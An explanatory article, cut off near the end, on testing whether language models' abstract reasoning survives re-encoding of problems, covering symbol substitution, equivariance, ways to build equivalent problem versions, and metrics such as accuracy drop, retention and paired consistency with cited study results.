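# Testing whether a language model's abstract reasoning survives re-encoding of the problem

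## What a re-encoding test asks

A re-encoding test gives a language model the same problem in two forms and compares the answers. Researchers use it to find out whether the model reasons from the relations that define the problem or can solve it only when it is written in familiar words and symbols.

If abc becomes abd, the expected answer for ijk is ijl, because the last letter is replaced by the next one in the alphabet. The same puzzle can be posed in an invented alphabet of six letters, in the order k, d, m, b, r, t. If kdm becomes kdb, then dmb becomes dmr, because r follows b in this alphabet. Anyone who still uses the ordinary alphabet will answer dmc. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string puzzles in 1985 as an idealised setting for studying analogy, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*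 (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025).

Writing one alphabet above the other makes the correspondence exact:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alphabet | a | b | c | d | e | f |
| Invented alphabet | k | d | m | b | r | t |

Replacing each letter in the upper row with the one below it turns abc and abd into kdm and kdb. The upper row has only six letters and stops before ijk, so the exact counterpart of dmb is bcd. The answer for bcd is bce, which becomes dmr.

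### Structure, encoding and equivariance

The structure of a problem is the set of relations and rules that fix its correct answer, whatever symbols express them. In the puzzle, the structure is the order of the letters and the rule that replaces the last one with its successor. The encoding is the particular symbols, words, format or medium in which the problem appears. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) explains that psychologists who study analogy use "encoding" to mean the way a structure is represented in memory. In a re-encoding test, the encoding is outside the solver, on the page or the screen.

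Re-encoding a problem means presenting the same structure in a different encoding, so that each answer in one form corresponds to exactly one answer in the other. If an invented alphabet used m for both c and d, a tester could not tell whether a solver who answered m meant c or d. The simplest re-encoding is symbol substitution, which replaces each symbol with another, one for one. A tester can also rotate a Sudoku board, or swap two lines of a computer program that do not depend on each other. The question has to spell out an invented alphabet but not the ordinary one, and this difference is hard to avoid.

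The ideal has a compact statement. Let x be a problem, H the solver and M the re-encoding, which applies to problems and answers alike. Then

H(M(x)) = M(H(x)).

On the left, the tester re-encodes the problem and the solver works on the new version. On the right, the solver works on the original and the tester re-encodes the answer. If x is the puzzle about bcd, the solver on the right answers bce, which the tester re-encodes as dmr. A solver that meets the ideal also answers dmr on the left. Such a solver is equivariant, meaning that re-encoding the problem re-encodes its answer in the same way and changes nothing else.

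The letters H and M come from Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective*. They treat abstract reasoning as extracting a pattern from a concrete case, then applying a rule to the pattern. One of their examples is the binary sum 01000110 + 00011111 = 01100101. With A for 0 and B for 1, it becomes ABAAABBA + AAABBBBB = ABBAABAB. The same rule for carrying digits still solves it, but a solver that has only memorized common sums of zeros and ones can't use them here.

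Other researchers have reached the same condition from different starting points. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models*, write it as D(gx) = gD(x), where D is the procedure that produces the answer and g is the rewriting. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) uses alpha-equivalence, a concept from logic that treats two expressions as the same if they differ only in the names of their variables. It presents a network with one parallel stream of computation for each interchangeable symbol. The streams share parameters, so renaming the symbols only reorders the streams, and the output is provably renamed to match. Ordinary language models have no such guarantee, so researchers have to test whether they meet the condition.

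Many models also pick their words partly at random, so two answers may differ by chance alone. Hong and colleagues therefore extend the condition to probabilities. If a model answers bce 80% of the time in the ordinary alphabet, it should answer dmr 80% of the time in the invented one. Each wrong answer should also be as likely as its counterpart.

Re-encoding often leaves the answer unchanged. If a tester renames the variables in an algebra problem whose answer is 12, the answer is still 12. M then has no effect on the answer, so the condition reduces to H(M(x)) = H(x), which is invariance. The same is true of yes/no questions. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) describes a line of people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and then asks about the two people at the ends. A second version rewords some statements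 ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them, which cannot change the correct answer.

Invariance means something slightly different in studies of a model's internals. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, define abstraction as f(t(x)) = f(x), where f is the network's internal encoding of a concept and t is a change of language or format. A model could encode the idea "next letter" identically for both alphabets and still have to write different letters in each. Internal invariance is therefore compatible with equivariant outputs, but neither establishes the other.

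A solver can be equivariant and still be wrong. One that always returns the string it received would answer bcd to the puzzle about bcd and dmb to the puzzle about dmb, which is perfectly equivariant but always incorrect. Hong and colleagues make the same point about models that are consistently mistaken. Agreement between encodings is therefore informative only when considered together with accuracy.

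### Two explanations of a correct answer

A model that completes the ordinary puzzle with ijl may have done so because its training text is full of letters in alphabetical order, and abc and ijk trigger a familiar pattern that happens to give the right answer. Contextually evoked abstraction is behaviour like this, which looks abstract but depends on familiar cues in the input. Without those cues, the model fails or gives a wrong answer, such as dmc. Alternatively, the model may have picked up the order and the successor relation themselves. Structurally grounded abstraction is behaviour that follows the relations in the problem and so carries over to any equivalent encoding.

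These two terms are working labels. The literature has no fixed definition of them, and researchers draw the distinction differently. Ma and colleagues contrast abstraction with memorization. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tests in constructed languages to argue that models achieve an abstraction mediated by meaning. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe a continuing debate over whether and how far models' reasoning depends on structured mechanisms.

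The same explanation also need not hold for everything a model does. When Ma and colleagues replaced the numerals in calculation problems, the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, fell by 42 percentage points. When they replaced only the operator signs, it fell by 11. Jiang and Zhai found that the effect of invented words was similarly uneven. Qwen3.5-27B answered 87.1% of their ordering questions correctly when the relation was a made-up comparative. With made-up words for directions, its accuracy on the reworded questions fell to 54.6%, where guessing gives 50%, even though the prompt stated which direction words were converses of each other. Unfamiliar vocabulary is evidently not the only difficulty, and a conclusion about one task may not apply to another. Deciding between the two explanations in a given case takes further diagnostic tests.

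A deeper objection is that structurally grounded abstraction sets its bar too high, at "any equivalent encoding". Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, consider it too strict to demand that an abstract reasoner handle arbitrary inputs without adapting. They give the example of a classical AI system whose rules are written in the logic programming language PROLOG. Most people would call those rules abstract, though nobody expects the system to run rules written in Python. On this view, needing a particular input format is a consequence of abstraction, not evidence that it is missing.

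Yun and colleagues' experiment gives the argument some weight. They took LLaMA2-7b, a small model from 2023 that did no better than guessing on text versions of two visual reasoning tests, and retrained only its input layer, which turns incoming text into numbers. The retrained model came close to a perfect score on both tests. But they acknowledge that the input layer may have learned some of the task as well as the format. They also found that practice on one variant of a puzzle sped up learning on others almost as much when the practice answers were scrambled as when they were correct, so the model mostly carried over familiarity with the symbols and little of the logic. The experiment therefore shows that a model can fail on unfamiliar input despite having a usable reasoning mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is general.

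### Performance and competence

The objection is a version of the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes it as the difference between what a system knows and what it does. Native speakers of English sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday", though they know how to conjugate the verb. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support. Their poor motor control hides what they know. Firestone also describes a case in which the competence itself seemed to be missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught sign language to one, but it still failed to acquire the grammar.

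In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance and competence without referring to knowledge, a concept that is awkward to apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student passes an exam by cheating or fails it by panicking despite being able to do the work. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers on language models almost always apply the distinction to successes rather than failures.

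Beger and colleagues show that accuracy can either overstate or understate a model's abstract reasoning. They gave reasoning models from 2025 a set of grid puzzles and asked for both the answer and the rule behind it. When the grids were presented as text, about 27% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 were based on a rule that was wrong or that missed the intended idea. When the grids were presented as images, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 5.8%.

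Some obstacles between competence and performance are specific to language models. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. A string such as ijk may be a single token or several, so changing the alphabet can change how the text is split as well as which symbols it contains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists tokenization, the length of the text, and the format of the prompt (all the text the model receives before it answers) among the factors that affect performance.

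The number of tokens a model can use for reasoning may matter most. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, usually by showing it worked examples and then rewarding it for correct answers, which a program can check. The user or developer can often limit how many tokens the model uses for these steps. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the same model can fail a problem under a low limit and solve it under a higher one, so failure under the low limit is poor evidence about its competence.

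Jiang and Zhai's ordering questions show how large the effect can be. On lines of 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% of the original versions correctly with reasoning switched off. At high reasoning effort, it answered 99.9% of the originals and 99.4% of the reworded versions correctly. In a separate set with 2,048 people, high effort still gave 94.0% on the originals but only 65.0% on the reworded versions. The researchers had also changed the mix of wordings in that set, so length alone may not explain the drop. Jiang and Zhai consider a model competent only if it correctly answers every instance in a family of problems, in every equivalent wording. A finite test can show that a model fails this standard, but success is evidence only for the range tested.

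### Why it matters

Researchers commonly credit a model with general mathematical reasoning when it does well on a set of mathematics problems, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). This assumes that the ability will carry over to problems in unfamiliar forms. Psychologists would ask about the test's construct validity, meaning how well a score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure.

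Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. One of their examples is AIME, an American mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger ones. Exams for humans also have little need to ask the same question in several wordings, but small changes of wording are known to affect language models, so Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to include such variations.

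A model's benchmark score can differ widely from its ability. The models in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* had difficulty with its constructed-language tasks, although one of them had scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The paper considers weak construct validity in some established benchmarks the likelier explanation. It rejects the alternative that the new tasks measure something else, arguing that much of what is called reasoning requires abstraction sensitive to meaning. However, a constructed language differs from a familiar benchmark in content as well as form, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to form alone. Re-encoding the benchmark's own problems changes their form while keeping their content the same.

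## How to build an equivalent version of a problem

To re-encode a problem, a tester writes down its structure, chooses what to replace, makes a one-to-one mapping, applies it to both the problem and the answer key, and then checks that the solution is unchanged. Replacing the symbols is easy, but it is hard to decide what belongs to the structure and to make sure that none of it has changed.

### Binary addition with letters

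The structure of the binary sum 0110 + 0011 = 1001 (6 + 3 = 9 in decimal) is a short set of rules: there are two digits; 0 + 0 is 0, 0 + 1 is 1, and 1 + 1 is 0 with 1 to carry; and the addition runs from right to left. The shapes of the digits are only encoding, so the tester can replace them.

The plus sign is encoding too. Ma and colleagues made separate versions with new symbols for the values, for the operation, and for everything, which is how they could tell that unfamiliar numerals did more damage than unfamiliar operators. Here only the digits change, with J for 0 and Q for 1:

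| | Original | Re-encoded |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 0110 | JQQJ |
| Second number | 0011 | JJQQ |
| Answer key | 1001 | QJJQ |
| Carrying rule | 1 + 1 = 0, carry 1 | Q + Q = J, carry Q |

A solver can now add using only the letters. In the rightmost column, J + Q gives Q. In the second, Q + Q gives J and carries Q. In the third, Q + J plus the carried Q also gives J and carries Q. In the last, J + J plus the carried Q gives Q. The result is QJJQ, as the key requires. A short program can run the letter rules on all 256 pairs of four-digit numbers, translate the results back into digits and compare them with ordinary binary addition.

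A tester has to make all the replacements at the same time. If they try to swap 0 and 1 by first changing every 0 to 1 and then every 1 to 0, all the original 0s and 1s in the sum end up as 0.

The tester also has to decide how much to tell the solver. If the prompt says that J stands for 0 and Q for 1, the solver may translate the letters back into digits. If the prompt gives only the letter rules, the solver can work without knowing that the letters replaced digits. If it gives only solved examples, the solver has to discover the rules as well as apply them.

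Ma and colleagues present each problem through examples. Their program replaces each distinct character in a problem with a random letter or digit, drawn anew for each problem. One of their problems uses the operation AND, which gives a 1 wherever both binary numbers have a 1. After the replacement, "binary_and" becomes "q5nbmvYbnD" and the equals sign becomes "z", so one of the examples has the input "JQJJJQQJ q5nbmvYbnD JJJQQQQQ z" and the output "JJJJJQQJ".

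The letter n in "binary_and" stayed the same because a random one-to-one mapping can send a symbol to itself. Some testers rule this out. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), which has language models invent new names for the parts of a planning problem, requires each new name to be a single word that differs from all the others and from the name it replaces.

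The examples must also determine a single answer. The sum in the table does this because it rules out reading J as 1 and Q as 0. Under that reading it would be 1001 + 1100 = 0110, but the last four digits of the sum are actually 0101. With AND, someone who takes J for 1 will think the rule is OR, which writes 1 wherever at least one number has a 1, and will still produce the right letters.

For harder problems, it helps to test whether people can solve the new version. Ma and colleagues gave four computer science undergraduates 16 problems from each of three sets. The students scored 97% on disguised operations on binary strings but only 47% on disguised text operations. They did not attempt the text problems in ordinary symbols, so it is unclear whether the examples did not determine the answers or the problems were hard.

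Programs can do much of the checking in formal subjects. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) checked every plan with VAL, which determines whether the steps are possible and reach the goal. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) ran disguised Java programs through the originals' tests and kept only those that behaved identically. These tests don't prove equivalence, because two programs can agree on every test and differ on other inputs. When no program can do the checking, as with a puzzle about an unfamiliar language, an expert has to solve the new version independently.

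### Families of re-encoding

Testers have many ways to change the form of a problem. Each holds something different fixed:

| Re-encoding | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol substitution | 0 and 1 become J and Q | The positions of the symbols and the rules for combining them |
| Renaming of actions and relations | "stack" becomes "act3" | When each action is possible and what it does |
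| Altered order | The clues appear in another sequence | The set of clues and everything that follows from it |
| Disguised spelling | An unfamiliar language gets new letters | Which word parts recur, and with what meaning |
| Formal or natural language | Sentences become lines of logic or code | The facts, the rules and the goal |
| Text or image | A grid of digits becomes a picture of coloured squares | The position and colour of every cell |

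Renaming is most common in planning, where a solver has to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In Blocksworld, a standard example, the actions pick up, put down and stack blocks. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) looked up 97,657 action names from planning competitions held between 1998 and 2014 and found all but ten of them in WordNet, a dictionary database. A model trained on text about stacking can predict roughly what a "stack" action does without the rules. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) removes this help by using labels such as "pred7" for the relation "on", and doesn't mention the change in the prompt. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that renaming has no effect on conventional planning software, which ignores the meaning of names.

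Reordering the parts of a problem keeps it equivalent only if their order carries no information, which is usually true of clues in a logic puzzle but not of digits in a number. Changing the spelling of words, as the linguistics benchmark LingOly-TOO does, also has to preserve the patterns the solver is supposed to find. If a language marks the plural with one letter, for example, the same replacement letter has to appear in every plural.

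Translating a problem between natural and formal language can change how hard it is for a model. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same Blocksworld problems in English and in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning. With one solved example in the prompt, it solved 206 of 600 in English and 75 in PDDL. On a set of 200 delivery problems, however, it solved 28 in each. The effect of the format evidently depends on the problem, even for the same model. Images also require the solver to read the picture correctly before reasoning about it.

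Two versions of a problem can have corresponding answers without being equally hard. *ExVerus* (2026) disguises programs in several ways, and a verification tool has to accept each result. Renaming a variable from "quotient" to "x" adds no steps, but the program takes longer to follow if y = 191 − 7x is split into two lines or if variables that do nothing or redundant branches are added. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argue that shuffling the alphabet makes a solver count positions in the new order, which language models did badly at the time, so failure need not reflect an inability to draw analogies. Where possible, a tester should choose a mapping that adds no steps, and otherwise measure the added work separately.

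### Three lookalikes

A paraphrase keeps to ordinary vocabulary. "Tom has three apples" may become "There are three apples in Tom's possession", and a model that relies on familiar words can still do so. A fall in accuracy would show sensitivity to wording, but steady accuracy would be weak evidence of abstract reasoning. Free rewording can also change the meaning slightly. Rewordings that follow an exact rule, like those in Jiang and Zhai's ordering questions, do meet the definition of a re-encoding.

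Another common variation puts new numbers into the same template. For example, three boxes of four pencils make 12 pencils, and five bags of six marbles make 30 marbles. Both problems use the same formula, but renaming symbols can't turn one into the other. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) pairs 214 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, with variants of this kind. These variants test whether a model can apply a formula to new values in familiar notation.

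*IsoSci* (2026) goes further and matches problems from different sciences. The pieces of knowledge used in the two solutions must correspond one to one, and the solutions can't share any of them. A solver who knows the gas laws may be able to solve one problem but not its partner in optics, only because they don't know the right formula. Such pairs help separate reasoning from knowledge, but a re-encoding should not change the knowledge required.

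Counterfactual tasks change the rules of a problem, so a question that looks the same has a different answer. This differs from re-encoding, which changes the answer only in the way the mapping dictates. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) popularised counterfactual tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which used eleven of them, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of Python that counts from 1 instead of 0. The simplest was two-digit addition in other number bases. For example, 45 + 36 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, where addition carries at nine.

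Whether two problems are equivalent depends on what the tester counts as structure. In base 9, 45 + 36 = 82 expresses the same quantities as 41 + 33 = 74 in base 10. These sums are re-encodings of each other if the structure is the quantities, but not if it is the digit-by-digit procedure, because only the base 9 sum requires a carry. Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 sums separately for each base, rather than pairing them this way, and tested whether skill in base 10 transferred to the other bases.

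A model that gives the base-10 answer to a base-9 addition problem may be unable to add in base 9, or it may have ignored the instruction. To distinguish these cases, Wu and colleagues added a "counterfactual comprehension check", an easier question whose answer also depends on the altered rule. For addition, they asked which number follows a given one. Half of the given numbers ended in the base's highest digit and half in 0. In base 9, 20 follows 18, whereas in base 10 it would be 19. But 11 follows 10 in both bases, so a model that kept counting in base 10 would get only half the questions right.

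These were GPT-4's scores, in per cent, when the prompt did not ask it to reason step by step:

| Base | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100 | 91.0 | 100 |

So GPT-4 had mostly understood the instruction but still added badly in the less common bases. Google's PaLM-2 may not have understood it. PaLM-2 scored 2.2% on base-9 addition and 53.5% on the check, close to what it would have scored by ignoring the base. Even passing the check isn't conclusive, since finding the next number takes less work than adding two numbers. In the Python task, the check required the model to run a small program, so the model could fail for reasons unrelated to the altered rule.

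Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, meaning the models had learned procedures specific to the usual conditions. They acknowledge that difficulty is hard to equalise, since base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. The gap also depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4 scored 38.6% in base 9 with step-by-step reasoning and no examples, and 88.4% with 16 worked examples. These results describe models from early 2023, but the method is still used.

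Wu and colleagues also raise an objection that applies more to re-encoding than to their own arithmetic task. If a tester only swaps words, a model can swap them back and solve the familiar problem, perhaps from memory. In one of Ma and colleagues' transcripts, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking read Z as 0 and 3 as 1, did the operation in binary and converted the result back. A model that translates this way can give perfectly equivariant answers even if it can reason only in the familiar encoding. But translation is itself a skill that depends on the relations in the problem, and models can make mistakes in it. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) had seven models restore disguised programs to a readable form before working on them, and six of the seven became less accurate.

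### Choosing the replacement symbols

A random string such as "rcxxy" has almost no associations, but a solver has to copy it exactly and remember what it stands for. An unrelated word is easier to copy but has a meaning that the solver must ignore. A misleading word suggests a particular wrong answer. The tokenizer may also split rare characters into several tokens, though *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), which replaced programming keywords with letters from an ancient script, found that this splitting explained little of the difficulty.

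*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of replacement on the same five sums of numbers with three to five digits. Each kind replaced every digit, the plus sign and the equals sign. Each prompt contained a table of the replacements, so the solver only had to translate and add. In one prompt, 34825 + 6071 = became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct response is 40896, or its equivalent in the new symbols, "is answer the studio ,". A model that responds "Paris" has answered the question about France instead of doing the addition.

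The symbols formed meaningless letter strings, unrelated words, a statement, a request for a longer text or a question with a one-word answer. Four models attempted each of the five sums ten times under each condition. The table gives the percentage of all attempts that ended in the correct sum:

| Replacement symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
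| Unrelated words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Request for a longer text | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| One-word question | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

Most errors were wrong sums. GPT-4o never answered the sentence, but its accuracy still fell by more than half from the letter strings to the one-word questions. Only the two reasoning models, o1 and R1, answered the sentence, in 6% and 10% of their attempts at the one-word questions. De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that repeating the misleading words in a chain of reasoning may increase their influence.

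The study is small, with only five distinct prompts per condition, so one awkwardly worded prompt counts for a fifth of a condition's score. GPT-4o and R1 have identical accuracy in four of the five conditions, which would be a remarkable coincidence and may be a copying error. The study did not test ordinary digits, so it compares disguises with one another but does not measure how much accuracy drops from the original. Some questions also include the phrase "answer in one word", which may lead a model to skip its working. De Leeuw and colleagues concede that such wording could test something other than symbol manipulation.

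They conclude that language models have no genuine reasoning capacities. Their table doesn't support such a general claim, since o1 made no errors in four conditions and was right 94% of the time in the fifth. The table better fits a narrower reading, that for some models, symbols that form a request interfere with a calculation the same models can do when the symbols are meaningless. Misleading words aren't always harder for models than meaningless symbols, though. In Valmeekam and colleagues' planning problems, GPT-4 did slightly better with misleading names than with random strings. A tester who uses only one kind of symbol can't tell whether a failure comes from missing cues or from false ones.

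### Why each problem needs its own mapping

A result from a single mapping may depend on which mapping was chosen. Webb and colleagues built a set of 1,200 letter-string problems on one shuffled alphabet from an earlier study. This made the two studies easy to compare, but another order might have made the problems easier or harder. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead uses 15 sets of names for the same planning domain, one existing and 14 new.

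Models can also learn a particular encoding through training. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 2,000 re-encoded problems about binary strings. Its accuracy on new problems of that kind rose from 13% to 60%, but its accuracy on re-encoded text operations went from 27% to 25%. Training can therefore raise a model's score on one re-encoded test without giving it a general ability to handle new symbols. The text problems differed in their task as well as their symbols, so the experiment doesn't show which difference kept the improvement from carrying over.

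Such practice can happen by accident. Researchers usually publish their test problems online, where developers also collect training text. Once a disguise and its solutions have been online for a while, a new model may have been trained on them, and the disguise is then a familiar encoding. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) tested for this kind of exposure by asking models to complete the descriptions of ten published problems. The results suggest that GPT-4's training data included four of them and Claude 4's included five. These were original problems, but published disguises can enter training data in the same way.

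The remedy is to publish the program that draws the mappings and to run it again for each test. Two capital letters can stand for 0 and 1 in 650 ways, and a 26-letter alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders. If the tester records the random generator's starting value, other researchers can reproduce the exact problems. When re-encoding leaves the answer unchanged, the tester needs a new problem as well as a new mapping, because a model that has memorized the answer to an algebra problem can still give it after the variables are renamed, provided that it recognizes the problem.

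## How to score a model across encodings

A test with re-encoded problems gives two accuracies for each model, and the obvious comparison is to subtract one from the other. Ma and colleagues built a pair of scores on this idea, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. Γ (gamma) is the share of problems that a model solves in the original symbols. Γ_M is the share it solves after the mapping M has replaced the symbols. The accuracy drop is

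Δ = Γ − Γ_M.

They call Δ the "Memory Dependence Score" because they take a large drop to mean that the model has memorized particular symbols, but Δ alone doesn't show what caused the drop.

### The 2025 results

The benchmark has 9,095 problems in 82 sets. They cover ordinary arithmetic, arithmetic in other number bases, school mathematics from GSM8K, guessing a function from pairs of numbers, and operations on data such as bit strings and lists. Only the data operations also appear in re-encoded form, so Δ comes from them alone. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. AutoGen and ReAct are frameworks that run GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as one or more agents. "Steps" marks models that the prompt told to reason step by step. Accuracies are in per cent and drops in percentage points:

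| Model | Original | Re-encoded | Drop, new operators | Drop, new numerals | Drop, all new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, steps | 11 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 33 | 17 | 2 | 23 | 21 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, steps | 83 | 40 | 31 | 50 | 58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44 | 16 | 11 | 42 | 43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63 | 44 | 11 | 30 | 35 |
| AutoGen | 88 | 43 | 25 | 50 | 56 |
| ReAct | 83 | 25 | 41 | 59 | 70 |

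The drops don't exactly equal the differences between the first two columns. This is because the originals include square roots and dates, which have no re-encoded version, and the re-encoded column averages all three kinds of replacement.

Ma and colleagues also publish overall averages under the name Γ, but about half of the 82 sets in those averages are re-encoded. The best average for a single model, 54%, is therefore a mixture of Γ and Γ_M.

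### What the mapping leaves out

In the definition of Δ, the mapping changes the problem and the answer but leaves the description of the rule in the original symbols. Suppose a prompt explained that 1 + 1 = 0 with 1 to carry, and then asked for JQQJ + JJQQ. The solver would have to work out which letter stood for which digit before applying the rule. The prompt would be only partly re-encoded, so Δ would include any drop in score caused by decoding the letters.

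The actual prompts mostly avoid this problem because they give solved examples, in the same symbols as the question, instead of the rule. But in the original version, the name "binary_and" identifies the operation to anyone who knows it. When that name is replaced, the solver has to infer the operation from the examples, so part of the drop may be due to lost information.

Replacing numerals with random letters can also remove information. Some of the tasks ask for a sorted list or the largest number in a list, and random letters don't show which number is larger. The solver has to infer the order from a few examples, which may not be enough to determine it. Ma and colleagues attribute the large drops for numerals to memorization, but the missing order could account for some of them. A fairer version would state the order of the new symbols.

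### Why a small drop can hide a complete failure

Qwen2.5-Math-7B has the smallest drop in the table, although it solved only 5% of the re-encoded problems. ReAct dropped 70 points and still solved five times as many. A weak model can only have a small drop, because the drop (Δ) can never be larger than the model's score on the original problems (Γ).

Δ can also rise when a model improves in both encodings. With step-by-step reasoning, QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on re-encoded problems rose from 17% to 40%, but its accuracy in the familiar encoding rose more, so Δ grew from 21 to 58 points. This complicates Ma and colleagues' suggestion that step-by-step reasoning may reinforce a model's dependence on familiar symbols, which they base on Δ often rising with it.

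They do recognize that a low Δ counts as evidence of abstraction only alongside a high Γ. Their formula for combining the two is

F = w₁Γ + w₂(1 − Δ),

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, a model that solves nothing in either form scores 0.5, and so does one that solves every original and no re-encoded problem. Substituting Γ − Γ_M for Δ shows why. Γ cancels and leaves (1 + Γ_M)/2, which is only the accuracy on re-encoded problems on another scale.

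Retention, or Γ_M divided by Γ, takes account of how much a model had to lose. An overlapping team, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A2RBench*, tested newer models on 351 puzzles about rearranging symbols in rows, grids and cubes, with a re-encoded partner for each. They report Δ, and retention follows from their accuracies:

| Model | Original (%) | Re-encoded (%) | Δ (points) | Retention (%) |
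|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 17.7 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.3 | 34.8 | 4.6 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 1.7 | 95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.9 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.8 | 17.1 | −0.3 | 102 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

GPT-5's drop is twice GPT-4o-mini's, but the two models kept similar shares of their original accuracy. Qwen3-8B solved nothing, so its Δ is zero, which Ma and colleagues describe as the ideal. A model can also have a small Δ and keep none of its original accuracy. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Qwen2.5-32B fell from 21% to 0% on planning problems when the actions were renamed.

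Retention is unreliable when the original accuracy is low. If a model solves two of 100 original problems and one of the re-encoded ones, its retention is 50%, but one more lucky answer on a re-encoded problem would raise it to 100%. Guessing also distorts retention. On yes/no questions, a model that falls from 90% to 50% has a retention of 56%, even though 50% is the accuracy expected from guessing. Subtracting that 50% from both accuracies gives a more sensible retention of zero. Testers should publish both accuracies so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

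### Comparing the answers problem by problem

Totals can't show whether a model solves the same problems in both forms. Take an invented example with 100 pairs:

| | Re-encoded solved | Re-encoded not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Original not solved | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The model solves 80 of the 100 original problems and 55 of the re-encoded versions, so Δ is 25 points and retention is 69%. Item-by-item consistency is the share of problems solved in the original form that the model also solves in the new form, which is 50 of 80, or 62.5%. Retention is higher because it also counts the five problems that the model solved only in the new form.

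Very different behaviour could produce the same totals. If the model had solved 55 problems in both forms, lost 25 and gained none, its consistency would be 69%. If it had solved 35 in both forms, lost 45 and gained 20, its consistency would be 44%. Δ and retention would be the same in all three cases.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, use consistency to define a memorization score, the share of all problems that a model solves only in the original form. In the invented example, the score is 30 out of 100, or 0.3. They calculated it for puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. After they trained Llama3-8B on such puzzles, it scored about 0.8 when the roles were swapped, because it solved most of the training puzzles but almost none of the swapped versions. Xie and colleagues warn that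 a low score may mean either that the model is reasoning or that it solves hardly any problems.

Equivariance also applies to mistakes. For the 15 problems that the model failed in both forms, a tester can translate the wrong answers from the re-encoded form back into the original encoding and check whether they match the original wrong answers. If they do, the model may be following the same faulty procedure in both encodings.

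### Testing whether the drop is due to chance

A model's answers vary from run to run, so it might lose 30 problems and gain five by luck. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes/no results, calculates how unlikely that is. It leaves out the 65 problems with the same outcome in both forms and counts the gains and losses among the other 35. If the encoding made no difference to the model's chance of success, each of these 35 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 5, in either direction, would then be about 1 in 45,000.

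There is also a quick approximation, which divides the difference by the square root of the sum:

z = (30 − 5) / √(30 + 5) ≈ 4.2.

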